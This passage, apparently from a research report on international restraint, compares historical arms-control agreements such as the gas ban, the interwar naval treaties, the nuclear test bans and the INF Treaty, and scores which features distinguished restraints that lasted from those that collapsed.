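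| Explanation | Gas (kept) | Submarines (broken) | City bombing (broken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Low usefulness | Fits in part | Fits | Fits in part |
| Strength of the rule | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Military culture | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for the restraint on gas. Italy in Ethiopia and Japan in China both used gas against enemies that could not reply in kind. Scharre and Lamberth hold that armies at war restrain themselves because they fear reprisals, not international disapproval. Fear of retaliation also fits the submarine case, because Britain depended on imports by sea far more than Germany did and could not do equal harm in return. But Britain and Germany could also bomb each other's cities, and both did so anyway.

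Gas was less useful than submarines, especially to an army on the move. It could still have done great damage on crowded landing beaches, such as those in Normandy in 1944. Bombing is harder to explain this way, because the early raids achieved so little. In 1941 a British inquiry found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. The Royal Air Force kept bombing, though Britain then had few other ways to strike at Germany.

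The strength of the rules is consistent with whether restraint held in two of the three cases. No treaty specifically limited air raids on cities, since governments had never adopted the rules that jurists drafted in 1923. Britain and Germany had both accepted the 1925 protocol against gas. But they had also accepted the 1936 submarine rules, which were just as binding and quite specific, yet failed almost at once.

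Legro's own explanation is military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about how it should fight. The Royal Air Force had built its identity around long-range bombing. The German navy saw the submarine as a way to destroy trade, while the British navy planned around battleships and was slower to use its submarines against merchant ships. Neither country's army considered gas a normal part of war, so neither prepared seriously to use it. On this view, soldiers judge what is useful partly by habit, and a weapon that no service wants is easier to restrain than its battlefield value would suggest.

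Culture fits all three cases better than any other single explanation, but three cases are too few to establish that it was the cause. Fear of retaliation and military usefulness together could explain much of the same pattern. Gas offered a modest advantage and risked terrible retaliation, while submarines offered Germany a large advantage at little risk. Culture is also hard to measure separately from behaviour. Legro partly addressed this by relying on prewar doctrine and planning, but a service may have neglected gas because its officers had correctly judged it to be a poor weapon.

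### What makes a weapon hard to give up

The submarine and bombing limits were also very hard to obey in practice, as Scharre and Lamberth point out. A submarine had no room for the crew of a ship it sank, and a bomber flying at night often could not find a factory, let alone avoid the houses around it. The gas ban did not have this problem, because an army could obey it simply by not using gas.

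Scharre and Lamberth drew this lesson from their survey of past attempts at arms control. They built on lists of factors that two legal scholars had compiled from history. Sean Watts listed what makes a weapon resist regulation of any kind, and Rebecca Crootof listed what makes an outright ban succeed.

| Factor | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effective weapons resist regulation | Useful weapons with no substitute resist bans | The most important influence on whether states want a limit |
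| Injuries | Weapons whose wounds field hospitals can treat are hard to ban | Needless suffering makes a ban likelier | Needless suffering makes limits more attractive |
| Harm to civilians | Not listed separately | Indiscriminate weapons are likelier to be banned | Makes limits more attractive |
| Threat to the existing order | Powerful states try to ban such weapons but rarely succeed | Not listed separately | Makes limits more attractive |
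| Public opinion | Notoriety can help | Can help, but is far from decisive | Not listed separately |
| Terms of the agreement | Not listed | Narrow, clear bans work better | Simple, clear limits work better |
| Countries involved | Not listed | Wide support helps, and so does support from the right countries | Easier when success depends on few countries |

Watts also lists novelty, which has a mixed record, and wide deployment, which makes a weapon harder to regulate. Crootof adds that an earlier treaty on the same weapon can help, unless new technology has since made the weapon more useful. Scharre and Lamberth add the ability to comply and to check compliance, through inspections or ordinary intelligence. They group all these factors by whether they affect how much states want a limit or whether states could make one work. Restraint is most likely when states both want a limit and could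 make it work.

All three lists treat military value as central. Scharre and Lamberth observe that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, but they reject the idea that states never give up anything useful. Military value is easiest to judge afterwards, however, and a historian who knows that states kept their submarines and gave up blinding lasers will naturally conclude that submarines were worth more. To avoid this circular reasoning, a researcher would need to rate each weapon using only what officials believed when they accepted the limit.

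The survey includes failures, so it avoids the worst form of survivorship bias. But Scharre and Lamberth weigh their factors by historical judgement rather than measuring how much each one contributes. Their list is a good source of factors to test, but it is less reliable for judging which ones matter most when several occur together.

### Twenty-two agreements in Europe

In 2024, William Lippert, an arms control researcher at Leiden University, looked for such combinations by comparing 22 agreements that limited conventional forces in Europe between the end of the First World War and 2015. He scored 13 as successful, five as partly successful and four as failures.

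His method, qualitative comparative analysis, groups cases that share the same conditions and checks whether they also share the same result. Lippert used four conditions:

- whether rival great powers took part;
- whether the agreement limited a country's forces as a whole (national limits);
- whether it demilitarised a particular area;
- whether the parties delegated its execution to an outside body, such as an international organisation.

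Each agreement also received a success score between 0 and 1. The method can find several routes to the same result, which a comparison of averages would miss.

No condition came close enough to being present in every success for Lippert to call it necessary. The clearest route to failure combined great-power rivalry and national limits with no demilitarised area and no outside body. The 15 agreements that involved rival great powers fall into five groups:

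| National limits | Demilitarised area | Outside body | Agreements | Average success score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | London naval treaties, Anglo-German naval treaty, INF, CFE | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Washington Naval Treaty, 1990 settlement for Germany | 0.70 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Settlements after each world war | 0.70 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Kosovo, Georgia, Minsk | 0.67 |
| No | Yes | No | Spitsbergen, Åland, Lausanne, Montreux | 1.00 |

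Lippert scores only two of the eight great-power agreements with national limits as fully successful, compared with six of the seven without them. Those two dealt with defeated or reunited Germany, not an arms race between equals. Lippert suggests that national limits are fragile because the balance between rivals keeps changing even when everyone complies. For example, the Warsaw Pact's collapse changed the balance on which the CFE treaty was based.

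The four agreements with perfect scores required much less of their members. Two of them demilitarised the Arctic islands of Spitsbergen and the Åland Islands in the Baltic. The Lausanne agreement of 1923 did the same for the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. The Montreux Convention, which replaced it in 1936, limited the passage of warships but let Turkey fortify the straits again, though Lippert still coded it as demilitarising an area. A great power could keep its soldiers off a few islands without limiting how many tanks it built. These were shallow restraints in Downs and colleagues' terms, and their high scores do not show that demilitarising an area would have saved a treaty on battleships.

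No simple rule fits the Kosovo, Georgia and Minsk agreements. All three are identical on the four conditions, but Lippert scored the first two as complete successes and the third as a complete failure. The Minsk agreements of 2014–15 were meant to stop the fighting in eastern Ukraine, and Russia's full-scale invasion ended them in 2022. Lippert attributes the difference to Russia caring more about Ukraine than about Kosovo and being largely satisfied with what it held in Georgia. That is plausible, but the four conditions don't include how much a party wants to change the situation. If that decided these three cases, it may have decided others too.

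Small coding choices also matter with so few cases. Four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 combinations, and the 22 agreements fill only nine. The Washington and London naval treaties belonged to the same system and ended on the same day, but they fall under different combinations because Lippert counted the Washington treaty as demilitarising an area, presumably because of its freeze on Pacific bases.

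The success scores depend partly on time. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025), a companion study that forms a chapter of a doctoral thesis, sets out criteria for a similar scale. An agreement fails if it ends within ten years in a war over the matter it was meant to settle. It is a partial success if it ends after more than 25 years, and it can be a full success if it is still in force and the parties have not fought over its subject. A young agreement can therefore score higher than one that worked for three decades. The Georgian ceasefire of 2008 received a 1, while the INF Treaty, which lasted 31 years, received 0.6 in the analysis of 22 agreements and 0.5 in the thesis.

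The thesis covers 19 of the 22 agreements and scores nine as successful, six as partly successful and four as failures. The three it leaves out were all successes in the larger set. Lippert gave the settlements after the Second World War full marks in one study and half marks in the other. Germany and its allies did not rearm for another war, but this was mostly for reasons other than arms control, so neither score is obviously wrong.

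In the thesis, Lippert scored how much authority each agreement gave to an outside body, from 0 to 9. That score accounted for only about 12% of the variation in success. The involvement of an international organisation mattered more. Seven of the ten agreements with one were fully successful, compared with two of the nine without one.

This might mean that outside organisations help restraints last, but their presence may partly reflect that someone was already able to impose the terms. Several of the agreements with strong outside bodies followed wars, and in Kosovo the outside body was a NATO force with its own troops. Rival great powers of similar strength rarely accept such organisations.

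Both studies include only agreements that took effect, so they can compare the CFE treaty with the Balkan arms limits of 1996 but not with the failed force reduction talks in Vienna.

### Telling weapons from civilian machines

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, avoided this gap by studying technologies instead of treaties. They listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons in the modern era, whether or not anyone managed to limit them. They split the technologies that had changed greatly into periods, which gave 29 cases. They then asked whether states had reached agreements and how those states had arranged to check compliance.

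They expected two properties to matter. The first is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The second is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use it. Inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, while inspecting a drone factory could reveal a great deal.

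| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, with agreements on both | 16 cases, with agreements on many, checked by spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, with agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology | 5 cases, with an agreement only on biological weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The conflict in Coe and Vaynman's model between detecting cheating and protecting secrets is worst there because of the technology itself. Its five cases are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to join them, and suggest that states try to limit harmful behaviour instead of the technology.

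Space technology is their best evidence because it moved from one category to another. Early satellites did a few recognisable jobs, and American officials thought they could detect weapons in orbit with their own intelligence, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no provisions for verifying that there were none. In the 1970s, satellites spread through the armed forces and the economy, and spacecraft became able to approach and dock with other craft, a manoeuvre that could be used to repair a satellite or wreck it.

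The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 without reaching an agreement. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections thorough enough to help would expose too much. The two governments overcame similar problems for missiles in the INF Treaty, so poor relations cannot be the whole explanation.

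Soviet missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from space rockets. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze in 1964, Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known centres. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change made limits on missiles easier to check, even without better satellites. It may therefore be another reason SALT I succeeded where the freeze had failed.

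The theory predicts no agreements in the dead zone, but the Biological Weapons Convention is one. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support because it has no effective verification. That description is reasonable, but if a missing treaty and a weak treaty both confirm the theory, only a well-verified treaty could count against it. Motor vehicles and drones raise another doubt, since states may have left them unrestricted because they saw little to gain from limits.

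Vaynman and Volpe tried to exclude technologies of that kind by leaving out components, communications equipment and manufacturing methods. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone with no agreements, so including them would have made the theory look stronger for the wrong reason, as counting idle proposals can.

Their study explains which agreements states can make, but does not measure how long those agreements last. It counts the naval treaties as agreements reached, even though they ended in 1936.

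### How long agreements stay in force

Researchers can study duration directly with survival analysis, a method borrowed from medicine. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* applied it to 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko treated an agreement as ended when it dropped off the State Department's yearly list of agreements in force. Agreements still in force at the end of the study period stayed in the analysis, which avoids the error in Kelly's chart of prohibitions.

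The question was whether legal form affects duration. A treaty in the American sense needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can conclude an executive agreement with a simple majority in both houses of Congress, under authority that Congress has already granted, or sometimes alone. International law treats the two as equally binding. Nyarko estimated their hazard rates with the model

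*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*βx*)

where *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard rate of a baseline agreement at age *t*, *x* stands for features such as legal form, and *β* measures how strongly each feature raises or lowers the risk. The estimates for treaties were −1.17 when the president had relatively strong support in the Senate and −1.32 when support was weak. These figures mean that a treaty of any given age was about 70% less likely to end than a comparable executive agreement. For a typical agreement signed in 1982, the chance of ending by 2012 was 15% for a treaty and 50% for an executive agreement.

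The result held after controlling for the subject, the partner country and the president. Nyarko's explanation is that a president who fights for a two-thirds Senate majority shows other countries that the commitment is serious. The effect was slightly larger when Senate support was weak, which fits this explanation, though Nyarko calls that evidence preliminary.

The analysis did not control for how long the parties meant the agreement to last. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, considers this a major flaw because it treats a planned end as a failure. In a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, Koremenos found that more than half had a fixed term. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term.

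Planned expiry could produce Nyarko's result even if treaties were no more reliable than executive agreements. Suppose 10% of treaties and 47% of executive agreements are written to expire within 30 years, and 5% of the rest of each group break down in that time. After 30 years, about 15% of the treaties and 50% of the executive agreements will have ended. Nyarko estimated the same percentages, but in this invented example legal form has no effect on whether anyone breaks a promise.

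A fixed term can help cooperation last. The coffee agreement of 1962 set export quotas for a limited period because Brazil wanted to keep its large share and African producers expected to grow. Governments renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Counting each agreement separately would give several endings, although the cooperation continued for about 25 years. The naval powers also had a chance to adjust their ratio in 1935, but could not agree on a new one.

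Nyarko's data also contain few restraints on technology. Only 1% of the defence agreements were treaties, compared with 94% of the extradition agreements. Even if being a treaty does make an agreement last longer on average, the effect may not carry over to weapons restraints, because extradition treaties rarely stop a government from having a weapon it wants. The United States left both the ABM and INF treaties even though the Senate had approved them.

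In the master's thesis *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, Budlong (2021) looked only at arms control. Budlong started from Kreps's dataset, kept the 29 agreements that had entered into force, and counted an agreement as long-lived if it had lasted more than 24 years. Budlong used the same method as Lippert but with different conditions: a body to settle disputes, a system of verification, at least one nuclear-armed member, and a promise to transfer technology.

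Surprisingly, agreements without verification tended to last. Budlong suggests there may be an ideal amount of verification, enough to give confidence but not enough to cause constant quarrels. Budlong also cites Andrew Reddie, who found that compliance was most at risk with no verification and with the most intrusive kind.

The data give the result little support. By the thesis's own count, all the agreements that Budlong classed as short were still in force and had begun too recently to pass 24 years. Budlong acknowledges that removing them would leave no short agreements. The analysis therefore compares old agreements with new ones. The two most common combinations of conditions do not favour unverified agreements either. Six of the nine agreements in the combination without verification were long, compared with seven of the eight in the combination with it.

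Budlong counted a treaty as still in force if a successor replaced it, and classed the ABM, INF and CFE treaties as long-lasting because each lasted more than 24 years before it ended. The study therefore records the best-known collapses as successes, and it also leaves out failed proposals. It finds that long-lasting agreements need a nuclear-armed member and no technology transfer, but the makeup of the sample is a simpler explanation. Of the 29 agreements studied, 23 had a nuclear-armed member and 27 had no technology transfer, so almost any group drawn from them would show the same pattern.

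### Where the studies agree and conflict

The studies often reach different verdicts on the same case.

| Case | Scharre and Lamberth | Lippert | Vaynman and Volpe | Budlong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Unsuccessful in the long term | Partial success | Agreement reached | Before the dataset begins |
| INF Treaty | Collapsed | Partial success | Agreement reached | Long-lasting |
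| CFE Treaty | Collapsed | Partial success | Agreement reached | Long-lasting |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Tacit restraint, successful but under threat | Not covered | No agreement | Not covered |

None of these verdicts is a mistake, because the researchers measured different things. Vaynman and Volpe looked for negotiated limits on anti-satellite weapons and found none, while Scharre and Lamberth looked at behaviour and found restraint. A feature that helps governments sign an agreement may not help them keep it, so the two studies can both be right even where they seem to disagree.

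The studies agree most clearly that restraint is harder when a state has much to gain by breaking it. Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth all say this directly. Lippert's results are consistent with it, since agreements limiting rivals' main forces did worst and those covering only a few islands and straits did best. Legro accepts that usefulness matters but doubts that it is a fixed property of a weapon, because armed services with different traditions value the same weapon differently.

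The studies appear to conflict on **verification**. Scharre and Lamberth think the ability to check compliance helps, while Budlong found long-lived agreements without any formal system for checking it. Part of the conflict disappears if we separate ease of checking from inspections. The interwar limits on battleships, for example, had no inspections. States also tend to demand inspections where cheating would be most tempting, so inspected agreements could fail more often even if inspections helped every one of them.

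The disagreement about **legal form** is harder to settle. Nyarko found that agreements made through the more demanding American procedure tended to last longer, but the binding submarine rules failed in the war that tested them, and the tacit restraint on anti-satellite weapons outlasted several treaties. Nyarko's sample is by far the largest but the least informative about dangerous technology. The studies of weapons have too few cases to separate the effect of legal form from that of the agreement's subject.

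Scharre and Lamberth think restraint is easier when success depends on few countries. But several of the agreements that followed Lippert's main route to failure had only two or a handful of parties. A small group may reach an agreement more easily, and each departure may then do more damage.

The agreement among these studies is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share cases. Four of them include the INF and CFE treaties, and three include the interwar naval treaties. Lippert's study and Scharre and Lamberth's both find that limits between rivals are fragile, but they base that finding partly on the same few collapses.

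## Which features separate the restraints that lasted from those that failed?

The published studies cover different cases and measure different things, so a fair comparison has to score every restraint on the same features. It also has to include restraints that failed, which some comparisons leave out. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), for example, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions, and treats all three weapons cases as successful arms control.

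### Fourteen restraints on one scale

The table below lists six restraints that lasted. Five are the treaties that people usually cite, and the sixth is the halt in nuclear testing since the 1990s. It replaces the bans on human cloning, which are a patchwork of national laws. The five restraints that collapsed are the 1958–61 nuclear test moratorium, the naval limits and three US–Russian treaties that ended after 2000. The last three are proposals that governments discussed but never adopted. All fourteen are well known and none was picked at random, so they cannot show how often restraints last.

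"Y" means that a restraint had the feature in the form that is supposed to help:

- **Low value**: no main party's armed forces badly wanted what it gave up.
- **Substitute**: the parties could lawfully pursue much the same end in another way.
- **Clear line**: they could recognise a breach without arguing over definitions.
- **Seen from outside**: they could detect an important breach without inspectors.
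- **Few parties**: the restraint could work with five countries or fewer.
- **Equal terms**: the same written limit applied to everyone.
- **Binding**: it was a treaty in force, or would have been.
- **Steady balance**: the main parties' relative strength changed little in the first ten years, or until the restraint ended.
- **Slow return**: no party could have resumed on a large scale within a year.

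The scores for every feature except the balance of power reflect what officials believed when the restraint began or when a government proposed it. The ten-year window keeps long-lived restraints from looking worse merely because power had more time to shift. Forty of the 126 scores carry a question mark, which means that a careful reader could defend the opposite score. Vaynman and Volpe published a codebook with their scores so that others could check them, and the rules here are much cruder than that codebook.

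| Restraint | Low value | Substitute | Clear line | Seen from outside | Few parties | Equal terms | Binding | Steady balance | Slow return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Survivors* | | | | | | | | | |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Y | Y | Y | Y? | N | Y | Y | N | Y? |
| Test ban, 1963 | N? | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N |
| Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, 1967 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N? |
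| Biological weapons, 1972 | N? | Y? | N? | N | N | Y | Y | Y | N |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Y? | Y | Y? | Y? | N | Y | Y | Y | N? |
| Halt in all nuclear tests, 1990s | N? | Y? | N? | Y | Y? | Y | N | Y? | N? |
| *Collapses* | | | | | | | | | |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | N | N | Y? | N? | Y | Y | N | Y | N |
| Naval limits, 1922 | N | Y? | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | Y? | Y |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | N? | N? | N? | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
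| INF Treaty, 1988 | N | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | Y | N | N? |
| New START, 2011 | N | N? | Y | N? | Y | Y | Y | Y? | N? |
| *Never adopted* | | | | | | | | | |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | N | N | N? | N | Y? | N | Y | N | Y? |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | N | N? | Y? | N | Y | N | Y | N | N? |
| Ban on multiple warheads, 1970 | N | N? | N? | Y? | Y | Y? | Y | Y? | N |
| *Number with the feature* | | | | | | | | | |
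| Survivors (6) | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Collapses (5) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Never adopted (3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Three features were markedly more common among the survivors than among the collapses: low value, a lawful substitute and ease of detection from outside.

### What the parties gave up and what they kept

Half of the restraints that lasted covered something that armed forces did not much want, and none of those that failed did. They had little use for bases in Antarctica. They also had less reason to put bombs in orbit, where any rival can track them, than in submarines, which can hide.

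The groups differ more in whether the parties had a substitute. All six survivors left the parties another way to pursue the same end, compared with two of the five collapses and none of the proposals. The laser ban allows "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily, and Scharre and Lamberth attribute part of the ban's success to this. Governments sometimes negotiate treaty wording that permits a substitute. The convention on cluster munitions forbids their use "under any circumstances", but its definition leaves out some weapons that release fewer than ten bomblets. Australia made sure that the wording excluded an artillery shell it already owned.

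The three restraints on nuclear testing are the best matched cases, since the same powers gave up much the same activity each time. During the 1958 moratorium, they had no good substitute for testing, and outsiders could not reliably detect small underground explosions. Substitutes and detection were both better under the 1963 treaty and the present halt, although laboratories developed many of the present substitutes only after the halt began. Both of these restraints lasted, but only the first is a treaty in force, which is some evidence that its binding status was not what made it last.

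From these three cases, we cannot separate the effect of having a substitute from the effect of being able to detect violations. According to *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, the Soviet Union would accept only monitoring from outside its borders. Leaving underground tests out of the ban solved this monitoring problem and also gave the weapons laboratories a substitute for the banned tests.

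In 1988 several governments proposed extending the 1963 treaty to underground tests, and the United States strongly opposed the change, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. Verification was probably not the whole objection, since the United States had signed the INF Treaty, with its intrusive inspections, only a year earlier. The parties and the treaty were the same, but the amendment would have removed underground testing as a substitute for the banned tests. This slightly supports the idea that having a substitute helped the original restraint last.

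A substitute can be adequate even if it is worse than the original. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judged that the 1963 treaty made tests much more expensive, which helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The superpowers could afford to test underground, which is partly why the treaty suited them.

The naval limits and the INF Treaty collapsed even though both allowed substitutes for the weapons they restricted. Navies built cruisers instead of battleships, but the new cruisers alarmed their rivals. The INF Treaty allowed missiles launched from ships and aircraft, yet the United States accused Russia of building banned ground-launched missiles. Perhaps a substitute helps only when it satisfies the party tempted to break the restraint without frightening the others, but two cases are weak evidence for that rule.

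### Seeing a breach from outside

Outsiders could detect an important breach of five of the six restraints that lasted but only two of the five that collapsed. This gap is less meaningful than it looks, because the INF Treaty and New START score "N" for needing inspectors, which they had. No undetected breach led to the end of either treaty.

Two treaties between the same superpowers also weaken the case that restraints last because violations can be detected. Both governments could use their own satellites and radars to check the 1967 ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit and the 1972 limits on missile defences. Both treaties were binding, set equal terms and depended on two countries. Only the ban on orbital weapons has lasted. The clearest difference is that the United States came to want missile defences, which had no lawful substitute, while neither country had much use for bombs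 in orbit.

Even the naval limits were harder to check than their "Y" suggests. Outsiders could count battleships but were poor at judging a ship's size. Downs and colleagues list the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser, each a fifth larger than announced. They also list two American carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, where the treaty allowed 33,000. They cite the historian Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, but cheating was not why Japan left the treaty.

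Ease of detection therefore seems to matter more for getting an agreement than for keeping one, which fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. It may still be necessary for some restraints. The biological weapons ban is the only lasting restraint that outsiders could not check, and the only one that a major party broke on a huge scale.

### Features that the failures had too

Legal form is the clearest example of a feature that seems important only when the failures are left out. Five of the six restraints that survived were binding treaties, but so were four of the five that collapsed. Scharre and Lamberth concluded from their larger survey that legal status has "little to no bearing" on success. In their smallest example, which involved no agreement, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet during the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught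 with one.

Exit terms do not separate the two groups either. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed the ending provisions of eight sets of agreements, including the ban on biological weapons, the ABM Treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Both the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has lost one member, and the ABM Treaty, which is no longer in force, allowed members to leave after extraordinary events. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice to leave, while the 1963 test ban, which is still in force, requires three months.

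Four of the six survivors had a clear line, as did four of the five collapses. Even the 1963 ban is partly unclear. According to the U.S. Department of State, it also forbids underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, which leaves room to argue about how much debris counts. Clarity may matter more in war. Scharre and Lamberth found that simple bans on a weapon did better than rules allowing it against some targets, and they suggest that complicated rules are more workable in peacetime. The table is a weak test of that idea because only one of its fourteen restraints, the laser ban, is mainly a rule about use in war.

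A steady balance of power was, if anything, more common among the restraints that failed than among those that lasted. The 1963 test ban and the 1967 ban on orbital weapons survived the Soviet Union's rise to nuclear parity in their first decade. Neither treaty set a ratio or ceiling that parity could upset. Shifts in power may mainly threaten restraints whose terms depend on the balance, such as the naval ratio.

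All five restraints that collapsed depended on only a few countries, compared with half of those that survived. This doesn't show that more parties make a restraint safer, because limits on the main weapons of great powers usually involve two or three countries, and those are the weapons that countries most want. A restraint can also last without every capable country joining. France and China never signed the 1963 treaty but now abide by it, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

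**Equal terms** separate proposals that governments adopted from those they did not. Ten of the eleven adopted restraints set the same written limit for everyone, while only one of the three rejected proposals did, and that score is doubtful. But four of the five restraints that collapsed also had equal terms. Terms can also be equal on paper when one side has a lead. In 1958, for example, the United States had tested more than twice as often as the Soviet Union.

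Five of the six restraints that lasted did so even though rivals could have resumed quickly, so readiness to resume does not necessarily make a restraint fail. When the moratorium on nuclear testing ended, the Soviet Union's readiness gave it a lead of several months in atmospheric testing. Battleships took years to build, yet Japan still left the naval treaties. Readiness seems to affect how much damage a collapse does, and how suddenly, more than whether it happens.

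### Exposure to temptation

A restraint's age is little evidence that it works if nobody wanted to break it. A restraint is tested only during its exposure to temptation, the time when a party could have done the forbidden thing and expected to gain from it.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, uses a similar but narrower idea. It looks for cases in which someone gave up substantial value because of harms that would have fallen on others. This excludes restraint out of fear of retaliation, because the party holding back is protecting itself. For each case, the project aims to record how much value the party gave up, which is a better measure than the "yes" or "no" used here.

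| Restraint | Years by the end of 2026 | Was it feasible? | Did a party want it? | Did the restraint hold under temptation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military activity in Antarctica | 67 | Yes | Hardly | Barely tested |
| Weapons of mass destruction in orbit | 59 | Yes | Little | Barely tested |
| Blinding lasers | 31 | Yes, for many armed forces | Somewhat | Weakly tested |
| Biological weapons | 54 | Yes | The Soviet Union did | No |
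| Nuclear tests above ground | 63 | Yes | Yes, though less once tests moved underground | Yes, in part |
| All nuclear tests | About 30 | Yes | Some laboratories and officials did | Yes, so far |

The six restraints that survived had lasted a combined 304 years or so, but 157 of those years come from the restraints on Antarctica, orbital weapons and blinding lasers. Another 54 come from the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union began breaking almost at once. The remaining 93 or so come from two overlapping restraints on nuclear testing.

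The eleven adopted restraints are not a fair sample, so the figures below are not forecasts, but they show how much it can matter to include years when hardly anyone wanted to break a restraint. All eleven together had five endings in about 397 years, or 1.3% a year, which would give a new restraint a 68% chance of lasting 30 years. Leaving out the three survivors that hardly anyone wanted to break gives five endings in 240 years, or 2.1% a year, and lowers that chance to 53%. Also counting the biological weapons ban as a failure from the start gives six failures in 186 years, or 3.2% a year, and lowers it to 37%.

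Environmental agreements raise the same problem. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a popular model of international restraint. Downs and colleagues argue that it gave countries little incentive to defect, and point out that most of the cuts came before ratification. They cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the protocol codified reductions polluters were already prepared to make. Governments later tightened the protocol considerably, so this criticism applies best to its original terms.

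Some restraints outside the table held despite temptation. Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in battle during the Second World War, although it had military value even against a prepared army. Scharre and Lamberth note that soldiers in masks see, breathe and shoot less well, and move more slowly. Each side expected the other to retaliate with gas if attacked with it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been tested for longer. When it took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. Nine have them now, and only North Korea has left the treaty. The forecasts may have been too gloomy, and some members never wanted the bomb. But others had the skill and a reason to build one. Many of those had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, which was a kind of substitute for having their own weapons. Inspections and the threat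 of sanctions made it riskier for the rest to try.

In these cases a tempted party had either another way to get what it wanted or something serious to fear if it cheated. The table provides little evidence about fear of punishment, since none of its eleven adopted restraints had automatic penalties. Trade offers a better test. Downs and colleagues predicted that more demanding rules would need stronger enforcement, and enforcement did become stronger when the World Trade Organization replaced an older, looser trade agreement. Under the old rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the verdict, and members authorised sanctions only once. Under the new rules, a verdict stands unless every member rejects it. The change fits their theory, though trade sanctions are much easier to apply in small amounts than a response to a new weapon is.

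### How firm is the result?

Dropping any single case does not change the direction of any of the three gaps. The smallest gap this produces for substitutes is six of six survivors against two of four collapses. The result for legal form depends more on individual cases. Without the 1958 moratorium, treaties are slightly more common among the collapses, and without the present test halt they are more common among the survivors. It is safest to conclude that any effect of legal form is too small to show up in so few cases.

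A harsher check is to resolve every doubtful score against the findings. Four of six survivors then had substitutes, compared with four of five collapses. The gap for detection also reverses, to three of six survivors against four of five collapses. Low value is still slightly more common among survivors, at two of six against one of five. The biological weapons ban could also be counted as a collapse, given the Soviet programme. Under the original scores, that would strengthen the findings on low value and detection, and leave substitutes at five of five survivors against three of six collapses.

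Hindsight affects the scores too. In 1972 a careful scorer would probably have written that nobody badly wanted biological weapons, because the United States had given up its own and the Soviet Union had agreed to do the same. The "N?" in the table depends on what defectors and President Yeltsin revealed about twenty years later. Hiding the outcome from the scorers would be fairer, but that is hardly possible with cases this famous, so the best test would use obscure ones.

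Several features also occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In all three cases where the restrained technology had low value, it also had a substitute, and a technology is worth less when there is another way to get its benefits. Low value and having a substitute may therefore be the same feature, close to the shallowness that Downs and colleagues describe. Technology and politics are just as hard to separate. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, talks on verifying the biological weapons ban failed partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. The article adds that the technology made those disputes harder, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for weapons.

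The table also has far too few cases for so many features. Nine yes-or-no features can combine in 512 ways, and the table has fourteen rows. All six survivors had substitutes, while only two of the five collapses did. If substitutes had nothing to do with lasting, the chance of that split would be about 6%. But the table covers nine features. If each had a 6% chance of producing such a gap by luck, and they were unrelated, the chance that at least one would do so is 43%.

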